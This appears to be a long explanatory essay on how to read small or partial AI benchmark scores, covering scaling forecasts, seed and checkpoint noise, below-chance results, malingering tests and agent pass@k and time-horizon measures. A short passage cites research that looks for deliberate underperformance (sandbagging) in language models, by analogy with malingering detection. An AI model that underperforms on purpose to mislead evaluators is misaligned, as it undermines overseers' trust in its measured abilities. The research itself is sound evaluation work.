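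PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that guesses at random will pick the right one of four options after about four attempts. If it can identify the answer on one attempt in 10,000 and guesses on the rest, its success rate rises from 25% to 25.0075%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 200 million attempts, and even a slight preference for one letter would have a larger effect. On an open question, the same ability would produce a correct answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and lucky guesses wouldn't obscure it. Hu and colleagues removed film titles that were common words from the emoji-movie task because a model could also produce those by chance.

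Some tasks didn't follow the formula. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, progress sped up as the models grew, so a curve fitted to the small models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, some of the smallest models' scores were still zero after 100,000 attempts. The ten-token calculation can't explain the acceleration, because Hu and colleagues prove that if every step of a task follows the formula, the whole task either follows it too or improves more slowly. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over in larger models, but they describe their evidence for this as superficial.

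### Fine-tuning small models to see what larger ones will do

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, proposed a method that also works when guessing can succeed. They fine-tuned small models by training them further on examples of the task. The jump above chance then came earlier, at a higher pretraining loss, and more examples moved it earlier still. Researchers can therefore measure where the jump occurs with several thousand examples, several hundred and so on, and extrapolate to the handful that fit in an ordinary prompt.

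They model performance as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to some value E, and as a rising straight line after that:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the level before the jump and A is the slope after it. The position of the jump depends on the number of examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They estimate all the constants together from the fine-tuned models, then set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

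Snell and colleagues tried this on four tests, using copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training. They then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how much more compute went into training the first successful model than into training the best model used for the prediction.

| Test | What it covers | How far ahead they could predict |
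|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These margins are useful but small. Snell and colleagues contrast them with OpenAI's report of predicting some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, in cases where the smaller models had already begun to improve. They also predicted, but couldn't check, that Llama 2 would need about 325 billion parameters to begin solving a set of hard programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter version solved 0.16% of them.

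A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't always mean that a model has the ability. Fine-tuned models scored somewhat higher even before the jump, and Snell and colleagues think this is mostly because the models had learned how often each answer was correct. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer from the training examples scores 2.6%. That is the right baseline for a fine-tuned model, even though guessing numbers at random would score almost zero.

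A bigger gap in the evidence is that larger models had already succeeded on all four tests. The experiments therefore show that the method can estimate when a jump will happen if there is one, but not how often it would predict a jump that never happens. Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change inside the model, or it may bring out an ability that was already there. A low score before fine-tuning would understate the small model's ability only in the second case.

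### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave MMLU's 14,042 questions to 56 models and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They measured performance by the probability of the correct option rather than by accuracy. Among models too small to beat chance overall, larger ones did worse on the hardest questions. On the easiest questions, performance first rose with size and then fell. The two trends roughly offset each other until performance on the easy questions began to rise again, at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six tasks.

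The smaller models seem to have been falling for a distractor. One of the hardest questions asks in which direction heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy", but small models gave it an average probability of only 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "doesn't". But they gave the same 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", so overlooking the negation can't be the whole explanation.

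Some of the pattern may have a less interesting explanation. Wu and Lo measured a question's difficulty by how well the small models did on it, then used the same models to plot the trends. Suppose the smallest models give each of four options a probability of 0.25, while slightly larger ones, knowing no more about the answers, give one arbitrary option 0.40 and the others 0.20. The favoured option will be right on a quarter of the questions. Those questions will look easy, and performance on them will seem to improve with size, while the rest will look hard and performance on them will seem to get worse. Average performance will stay at exactly 0.25. Among still larger models with different preferences, both trends will tend to reverse.

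One of the "easiest" questions makes this more plausible. It asks roughly what percentage of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models gave a probability of 0.44 to "90%", the first option listed, but they probably didn't know the answer. Wu and Lo could check this by measuring difficulty on one set of small models and plotting the trends for another, just as researchers choose a prompt using some items and test it on others.

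They also used the trends to forecast the jump, fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions for models below the threshold and averaging the two. On MMLU, this predicted the rise when a standard S-shaped curve didn't. But they had set the threshold by looking at where accuracy began to rise sharply, and had chosen the form of each curve after seeing the trends, so they used information a forecaster wouldn't have had. Splitting items by difficulty is still a good way to find out whether a flat average hides something, but it isn't yet a reliable way to predict when the average will rise.

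### Models that differ only in their random seed

Most of these studies trained one model of each size. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting values and the random order of its training data. Zhao and colleagues trained many models that differed only in their seeds, and found that on some tasks the models fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed.

In one experiment, small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. Across 200 seeds for each model size, the most common score jumped at a certain size. But the share of models that scored above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those models. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a smooth improvement with one seed and a sudden jump with another.

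The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the models' errors on a continuous scale, so an all-or-nothing metric didn't produce them. The same was true in an experiment with a pretrained model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. They replaced its final layers with random values and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, doing this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some of the models scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format, while the others scored 25% or more. The second group had learned the format, but a model at 25% is still only guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored roughly 25% or more with every seed.

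An average over seeds may therefore not describe any of the models. Suppose a developer trains five models and tests each on 100 two-choice items. If one gets every item right and the other four guess, they will average about 60, the same as a model with a weak ability. But another model of the same kind will score about 100 or about 50, and almost never 60. A developer who tests only a few seeds could also miss the ability completely. If one seed in five leads to success, five new models will all fail about a third of the time.

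Zhao and colleagues also found partial scores in individual models. They trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. The test used sentences on which the correct rule would score 100% and the simpler one 0%. Most models with three layers scored around 70%, apparently because they followed neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so a score of around 70% at three layers did not guarantee mastery at six.

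These models were tiny or partly rebuilt, because training hundreds of large ones would be too expensive. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in ordinary language models, using ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it. At each of the two largest sizes all ten did, though ten seeds are too few to rule out occasional failures. Models of the same size learned the task at very different points in training, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

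In the run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the right answer stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same point, the model changed which earlier words it used to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the later patterns of word use into the model from just before the jump, it gained most of the improvement. The earlier model therefore already had nearly everything else it needed for the task, though this was barely detectable from its answers. Each of these tests used a single prompt, and a broader test would probably show a less abrupt change.

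### How much a score moves near the end of training

Scores go up and down even within one training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, varied by 1.7 percentage points from lowest to highest. If the variation is roughly normal and independent between checkpoints, its standard deviation is about 0.4 points, and the best of the 30 checkpoints will score about 0.8 points above their average. A one-point rise between two models is therefore weak evidence of progress if only one checkpoint of each was tested. A confidence interval calculated from the number of items doesn't measure this variation, because every checkpoint answers the same items.

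Heineman and colleagues define a test's noise as the standard deviation of scores over the final checkpoints, divided by the average score. Its signal is the largest difference in score between any two comparable models, also divided by the average score. They checked how often small models trained on different datasets ranked in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models trained on those datasets. Across tests, the ratio of signal to noise correlated at 0.79 with how often the order held, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

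Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure often helped a great deal. The table shows results for models with 150 million parameters. The continuous measure is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. A random guess about which of two models would be better is right 50% of the time.

| Test | Order held, using the usual score | Order held, using the continuous measure |
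|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68% | 95% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 83% | 95% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73% | 73% |

On the two mathematics tests, the usual scores of small models were useless for choosing between them, but the models' probabilities contained quite a lot of information about which training data would work better. So Schaeffer and colleagues were right about the practical value of continuous metrics, even though some jumps remain. But it's easier to predict which of two models will be better than when either will be good. As Hu and colleagues point out, you can't convert a loss into an accuracy without first measuring how the two are related on that task.

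Averaging over checkpoints is another easy improvement. On the average of all 30 tests, it raised the share of correct rankings from 68.9% to 71.3%.

### When a small rise predicts later success

A small rise above chance is most informative when it continues over several model sizes and guessing can't produce it. A success rate that goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 is good evidence that the next larger model will do better, though all three models would fail almost every item on an ordinary test. Even then, the prediction is only safe for a model a few times larger, since neither Hu and colleagues nor Snell and colleagues confirmed a prediction more than about four times ahead in compute.

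A rise of a few points on a multiple-choice test needs much more evidence before we can trust it. The rise should be larger than the variation between checkpoints, appear with several seeds, and hold on new items. GPT-3 scored about 55% on one part of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing gives 50%. Wei and colleagues report that this advantage over guessing disappeared on the separate test set and didn't seem to come from the model's size.

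Even a real trend may not continue. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that performance on particular tasks usually does not follow a predictable curve, and that a trend in one experimental set-up may not hold in another. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, reported that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. They also found that small models are unusually sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Some apparent jumps could therefore come from comparing badly tuned small models with adequately tuned large ones.

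Signals from inside a model may eventually give earlier warning of an ability than its answers do. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested this on 466 small training runs, some of which were deliberately blocked from learning the ability. Alarms based on a single signal failed because they also went off in runs that looked promising but never succeeded. The only early signal came from the developing internal mechanism. The final forecasting method gave no false alarms in 18 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Its calibration didn't carry over to different training conditions.

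Predictions that an ability will never appear need even more caution. After GPT-3 failed on Word in Context, its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and about eight times the training compute, later did clearly better than chance.

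## Scores reliably below chance

Before an ability appears, a model's score sometimes falls well below chance. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 two-choice items right. By the binomial test, a guesser would get 40 or fewer right 2.8% of the time, exactly as often as 60 or more. A score of 40 is therefore as good evidence as a score of 60 that the model's answers depend on the items. Reversing every answer would raise the model's score to 60 but leave a guesser's expected score at 50.

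With more than two options, a low score is still evidence against guessing, but it is less useful for finding the right answers. If a model picked a wrong option on all 100 items of a four-choice test, it would almost certainly not be guessing. But someone who ruled out the model's answer on each item would still have to guess among three options, and would average only about 33 right.

### A preference for the repeated name

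In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found a large dip of this kind in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved 154 copies of each model during training. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. A model was right if it gave Mary a higher probability than John, so guessing scores 50%. The order of the names varied, so the models couldn't work out the answer from position alone.

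The model with 160 million parameters started near 50%, fell to 31.7% after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and later got nearly everything right. Two larger models fell to 29.3% and 36.3% before recovering. Meanwhile, the first model kept getting better at predicting ordinary text, and its loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

These low points are the lowest of many scores, so they should be read with the same caution as the score from the best of many prompts. But if a model guessed on 300 prompts at each of 154 independent checkpoints, its lowest score would average about 42%. In nine more training runs that varied the seed, the order of the data or the starting values, the lowest scores ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. On 34 handwritten sentences with more varied wording, the 160-million-parameter model got one right at its low point.

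An open-ended test would have missed the model's preference for the wrong name. At the low point, the model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, but on nearly 99% of prompts its most likely next word was neither. Someone reading only its output would have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to two mechanisms involving attention heads, parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to the point where it predicts the next one. Early in training, some heads copy names from earlier in the sentence, which favours the repeated name. Another head begins to suppress that name only later in training.

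In their simplest experiment, they replaced the second "John" with a third name, so that no name occurred twice. Accuracy rose from 30.9% to 50.4%, which suggests that the repetition caused the whole shortfall. To find the heads responsible, they used separate prompts to select 21 of the model's 144 heads, then replaced each one's output with its average output on sentences without a repeated name. This raised the log odds of the correct name by 0.80, while 200 sets of similar heads had almost no effect in a comparable test. When they changed which name the selected heads read at the first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead. This is good evidence that the heads were copying a particular name and not just reacting to repetition.

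Dahiya and Blondin identified the suppressing head as the one whose replacement did the most damage in the fully trained model. At the low point, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name. A thousand steps later, it gave 85%. Copying the head's final parameters into the early model raised accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3%, so the output was not simply correct but too weak.

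This explains the dip well in the three models they studied most closely, but it doesn't explain why copying develops first. Copying may develop first because it is usually helpful. Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny models on sequences of symbols in which copying the last symbol was right at least 90% of the time and a different rule applied to the rest. In all ten runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance at some point.

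A dip below chance doesn't guarantee that a model will later learn the task. Two small models that Dahiya and Blondin trained on ordinary web text favoured the repeated name for much of their training, and one still did at the end. A below-chance score on this task shows that a model responds to repetition, which the right answer also depends on, but the model may never learn to use repetition correctly.

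### A cue that helps on some items and hurts on others

A misleading cue can also keep scores below chance throughout training. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether dozens of language models gave higher probabilities to unlikely events than to impossible ones, using sentences that differed in one word. One example was "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" and the same sentence ending in "medication". Only the guest could discover a cure, but "medication" is more closely related to the rest of the sentence.

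Each condition had 154 English sentence pairs, and the conditions differed in whether each of the two words was related to its context. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B preferred the possible sentence, next to the expected scores of an imaginary model that chose the more related word and guessed when neither was more related.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Relatedness alone |
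|---|---|---|---|
| patient (related) | stamp (unrelated) | 97.4% | 100% |
| patient (related) | medication (related) | 79.4% | 50% |
| guest (unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 79.4% | 50% |
| guest (unrelated) | medication (related) | 31.0% | 0% |

The same tendency gives Llama a near-perfect score in the first row and a score well below chance in the last. Someone who tested only pairs like those in the first row would probably conclude that the model had mastered the distinction between possible and impossible events. Llama would score about 60 out of 100 on a test with 44 pairs of the first kind and 56 of the last, which looks like a weak ability across all the items. Matched controls can reveal the cue, as they did with the false-belief stories, but only if the tester reports the conditions separately.

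Llama must use something besides relatedness, because it scored 79.4% when the two words were equally related or unrelated. That score doesn't necessarily show knowledge of what is possible, though, because all the impossible sentences put an inanimate thing in a role that requires a living being. A model that had only learned that a person usually follows "discovered by the" would also do well on them. Word frequency also affected the scores.

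No model beat chance on pairs like the one in the last row. Scores ranged from 16.8% to 42.6% in English and from 22.4% to 50% on 57 similar pairs in Mandarin. Michaelov and colleagues also followed Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters through training. The models generally improved on the other comparisons but never learned to do better than chance on this one. If anything, the larger ones seemed to get worse.

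These results are based on the probabilities that base models with at most 14 billion parameters assign to sentences. As with grammar, a model that gives a sentence a high probability might still reject it when asked. People may also write a loose or mistaken sentence about a medication more often than a sensible one about a guest discovering a cure, so a model that predicts text well may not always assign the higher probability to the possible event.

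### Small shortfalls and the length of answers

When a score is only slightly below chance, the cause may have nothing to do with what the answers mean. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one condition, all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

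share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(incorrect))

A model that had learned only how often each solution appeared would have a share of exactly 50%. (This is an average of probabilities, not an accuracy, so a share of 49% doesn't mean that the model preferred the correct solution on 49% of problems.)

| Parameters | Share on all problems | Share when the solutions were equally long |
|---|---|---|
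| 3.5 million | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 48.8% | 49.3% |

In an earlier draft, Krestnikov attributed the low shares to the simplicity of the false rules. But the incorrect solutions were also 0.58 tokens shorter on average. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every extra token lowers it. Suppose two solutions are equally probable except that the correct one has an extra token with a probability of 0.8. The correct solution's share will be 0.8/1.8, or 44%, even if correctness has no effect on the probabilities the model assigns.

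Krestnikov has withdrawn the earlier explanation and now attributes the shortfall to length. This slightly overstates the effect of length, because matching the lengths removed only about half of the shortfall. For the smallest models, the remaining gap is 3.3 percentage points, which is more than ten standard errors, as estimated from the variation between four training runs. Length clearly distorted the measure, but something else may have distorted it too. Krestnikov sensibly draws no conclusion about a preference for falsehood.

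Whether a much lower share from the same study is below chance depends on the baseline. In another condition, the errors were random, and Krestnikov compared the correct solution with every incorrect one that the error generator could have produced, about 12 per problem. The smallest models gave the correct solution a share of 18.6%. A model that had learned the training frequencies would still give it 50%, because only one of the incorrect solutions had appeared in training. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over the 13 solutions would give it about 8%. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the incorrect one that had appeared in training, the same models gave the correct solution a share of 65.5%.

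### People who know the answer and avoid it

Psychologists and psychiatrists use below-chance scores to detect malingering, which means faking or exaggerating symptoms. In a forced-choice symptom validity test, the examinee must choose between two answers, guessing if necessary. Someone who really can't remember or perceive the right answer should score near 50%, so an examinee who keeps choosing the wrong answer must usually have some way of identifying the right one. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls below-chance scores the best determinant of malingering in such tests.

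*Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who said "I do not know" even to single-digit sums. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time in more than ten trials. A guesser would get ten in a row wrong about once in 1,000 attempts. Another suspect got only 5 out of 22 right, and a guesser would score that low 0.8% of the time.

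The probability alone doesn't prove that the first suspect could add up the coins. In the first trial he chose three coins worth 70 yen over a single 100-yen coin, and in the second he chose three coins worth 30 yen over two worth 51. Someone who believed that more coins meant more money would have made the same mistakes. Tsuji ruled this out by varying whether the more valuable set had more or fewer coins, and which side it was on. Without those controls, the suspect could have been in the same position as Llama with the guest and the medication. Even with them, someone who thought the question was which set was worth *less* would get every answer wrong. The score is therefore better evidence that he could compare the values than that he meant to deceive, though his behaviour in the interview also suggested deception.

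A score near chance doesn't show that someone is honest. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies, forced-choice tests detect 40% to 60% of people who fake an impairment and correctly classify about 95% of genuine performers. Many of the undetected fakers deliberately mix right and wrong answers to score near 50%.

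However, people are bad at imitating chance. When they try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Orthey and colleagues asked students to fake red-green colour blindness and analysed 73 who had tried to answer randomly. In the standard version of their 100-trial test, the number of switches between right and wrong answers distinguished a faker from a simulated guesser 69% of the time, where chance is 50%, but the total score could not distinguish them. Switching was less useful in a second version, in which the colours varied in how faint they were, but some students could be detected in that version because they answered differently when the colours were fainter.

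Giving several tests also helps. In *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) examined results from 1,032 people with alleged brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain, and found that a below-chance result was more likely with several tests than with one. But each extra test gives a genuine patient another chance to score low by bad luck, so the results need correcting for multiple comparisons.

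A tester applying this reasoning to a language model would have to rule out misleading cues, because the Pythia models scored far below chance with no sign that they knew the right answer and were hiding it. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for the clinical signature of deliberate underperformance in small language models and didn't find it.

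## Agent tasks: partial success where guessing cannot work

Comparing a score with guessing makes sense for a choice between two sets of coins, but it is useless for an agent. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, browse the web or use other programs over many steps. Random actions would almost never find the right file or produce a floor plan that a client would accept, so one genuine success is enough to rule out guessing.

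The open questions are how often the agent succeeds, on which tasks and under what conditions. As with 60 right answers out of 100, the total from a single run can't show whether the agent would complete the same tasks every time or has a similar chance of completing each one.

### One run, any run and every run

The remedy is to run the agent several times on each task. Let pᵢ be the probability that it completes task i in one run, and suppose that the runs are independent. Its expected scores are then

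one run = average of pᵢ

any of k runs = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

all k runs = average of pᵢ^k

Papers often report success on agent tasks as pass@1 (the success rate on a single run), pass@k (the share of tasks solved in at least one of k runs) and pass^k (the share solved in all k runs). If every task has the same probability of success, pass@k and pass^k can be calculated from pass@1. If the probability differs between tasks, pass@k is lower than the calculated value and pass^k is higher.

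*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) reports all three scores. Its agents work on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. Each task is a request from the phone's owner, and a checking program compares what the agent does with a list of required actions. There are four kinds of task, with 160 tasks of each kind. Seven agents attempted every task three times in English and in each of ten other languages. The table shows the English results for Claude Opus 4.7, with the scores it would get if all tasks of a kind were equally hard for it.

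| Kind of task | One run | Any of three | All three | Any of three, if equally hard | All three, if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 79.4% | 88.1% | 69.4% | 99.1% | 50.1% |
| Search | 84.0% | 95.6% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 59.3% |
| Adaptability | 63.9% | 75.6% | 49.4% | 95.3% | 26.1% |
| Ambiguity | 58.0% | 71.6% | 43.2% | 92.6% | 19.5% |

The execution scores are exactly consistent with the Opus agent completing 111 of the 160 tasks in all three runs, 18 in two, 12 in one and 19 in none. If it had a 79.4% chance of completing each task on each run, we would expect it to complete about 80 tasks in all three runs and only one or two in none. So Opus nearly always completes some of these tasks and nearly always fails others.

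The difference grows with the number of runs. From the same counts, the correlation between two runs of one task is about 0.62, where 0 would mean that all tasks were equally hard and 1 that every task always had the same outcome. If the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with that correlation, Opus would complete about 60% of the tasks ten times out of ten. With a 79.4% chance on every task, it would complete only 10% of them ten times out of ten. (This extrapolates a long way from three runs, so the 60% is only a rough guide.)

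Running each task three times gives much more information about the whole set of tasks than about any one of them. An agent that succeeds three times in a row on a task could still, at the 95% confidence level, have a success rate as low as 37% on that task. Anyone who plans to use an agent repeatedly for one job should therefore test it many times on that job.

The choice of score also affects comparisons between languages. Averaged over the four kinds of task, Opus scored lower in the other ten languages than in English. The gap was 9.1 percentage points when success on any of three runs counted, 14.0 on a single run, and 17.5 when all three runs had to succeed. Caciolai and colleagues use the any-run score as their main measure so that readers can compare it with earlier results, but it shows a gap about half as large as the all-run score does. On execution tasks, Opus had the same any-run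 score in Turkish and Hindi, 77.5%, but its all-run scores were 45.6% in Turkish and 30.0% in Hindi.

Repeated runs can also help identify faulty tasks. Caciolai and colleagues investigated tasks that Opus completed in English but failed in translation. When Opus never succeeded in the other language, they traced 59% of the failures to a bad translation and 33% to the agent. When it succeeded in some runs, they traced 12% to the translation and 75% to the agent. A mistranslation that makes a task impossible causes every run to fail, so a task that a good agent never completes may be broken.

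An overall score near zero can be misleading for similar reasons. Kimi 2.6 scored near zero with the software that Caciolai and colleagues used for the other agents, because that software dropped parts of the model's output, including its instructions to the apps. With different software, it completed 73.8% of the English execution tasks in at least one of three runs, so it would have been a mistake to attribute the near-zero score to the model alone.

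### Freelance projects, from 2.5% to 41.3%

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on much larger tasks. They collected 240 projects that professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, product design and game development. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects for which the agent's work was accepted.

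In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, with a Wilson interval of 1.2% to 5.3%. The worst agent completed two projects, so the scores were almost useless for ranking the agents. About a year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The interval for 41.3% of 240 projects is 35% to 48%, so the improvement since 2025 is far too large to be chance.

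The successes in 2025 were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts, so the 2.5% wasn't evidence of a weak ability spread evenly across all the projects. An agent might have separated vocals from a backing track fairly reliably but been unable to produce an eight-minute video. The score does show that someone who gave one of these agents a randomly chosen project would almost certainly have had to reject the result.

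The 41.3% shows that Fable 5.2 can complete a substantial share of such projects, but not how consistently. If it always completes the same 41.3% of them, its any-of-three and all-three scores are also 41.3%. Those scores are about 80% and 7% if it instead has a 41.3% chance on every project. The actual scores are presumably somewhere in between, as they were for Opus on the simulated phone. The three evaluators' votes don't measure consistency, because all three judge the same piece of work.

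A client mainly needs to know whether anyone can predict which projects will succeed. If the successes fall in recognisable categories, the client could hand over projects in those categories and keep the rest. Otherwise, someone has to inspect every result, and more than half will be unacceptable.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Another way to describe partial success is to ask how it changes with the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does this for software tasks, mainly in engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent six times on each, and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In a simple form, the curve is

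P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 0.8. Both measure the difficulty of tasks by human time. Neither is the length of time for which an agent can work alone, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

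METR puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, puts its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes. The 50% horizon is thus about 5.5 times the 80% horizon. It would be about 3 times as long if length were all that mattered and every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, so the agent must fail some short tasks and complete some long ones for reasons other than length.

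The repeated runs confirm this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task, all six runs would have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks. A 50% horizon of two hours is therefore an average across two-hour tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one.

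Horizons have grown quickly since then. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours. The 80% horizons are much shorter. At one point in 2026, the highest was 1 hour and 10 minutes, when leading models had 50% horizons of several hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the result: some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models perform worse on tasks that need judgement. When models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's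 staff judged none of the designs useful.

The long horizons are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model completed some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to set an upper limit. METR later warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The human times are uncertain too, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, though the estimated speed of progress hardly changed.

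Task difficulty for a model also doesn't rise evenly with the time humans need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a model's 80% horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small gain in reliability could lengthen it by many minutes.

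Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar, that reliability is the main weakness of these systems, and that nobody has shown the same growth at 95% or 99%. He is right that we can't assume the same growth at those levels. By the formula above, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute, but that number depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the results a lot. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

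The 50% horizon also partly reflects reliability, because an agent can complete a long task only if it avoids or repairs mistakes at many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, and a higher threshold would not change that. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that people read too much even into the 80% figures, because every task can be scored automatically and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences, and has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that at 80% success, OpenAI's own measure of real work inside the company grew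 much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest. An 80% horizon is therefore good evidence of how models perform on clean software tasks, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform in ordinary jobs.

### Credit for getting part of the way

When an agent never finishes a task, testers can still measure how far it gets, for example by comparing its unfinished work with another agent's. Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators pick which of two agents' work on the same project was closer to completion, then converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated agent's work is picked. Manus was 98 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and both were about 500 points or more below the human professionals. The ratings showed steady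 progress between models while automation rates were all near zero.

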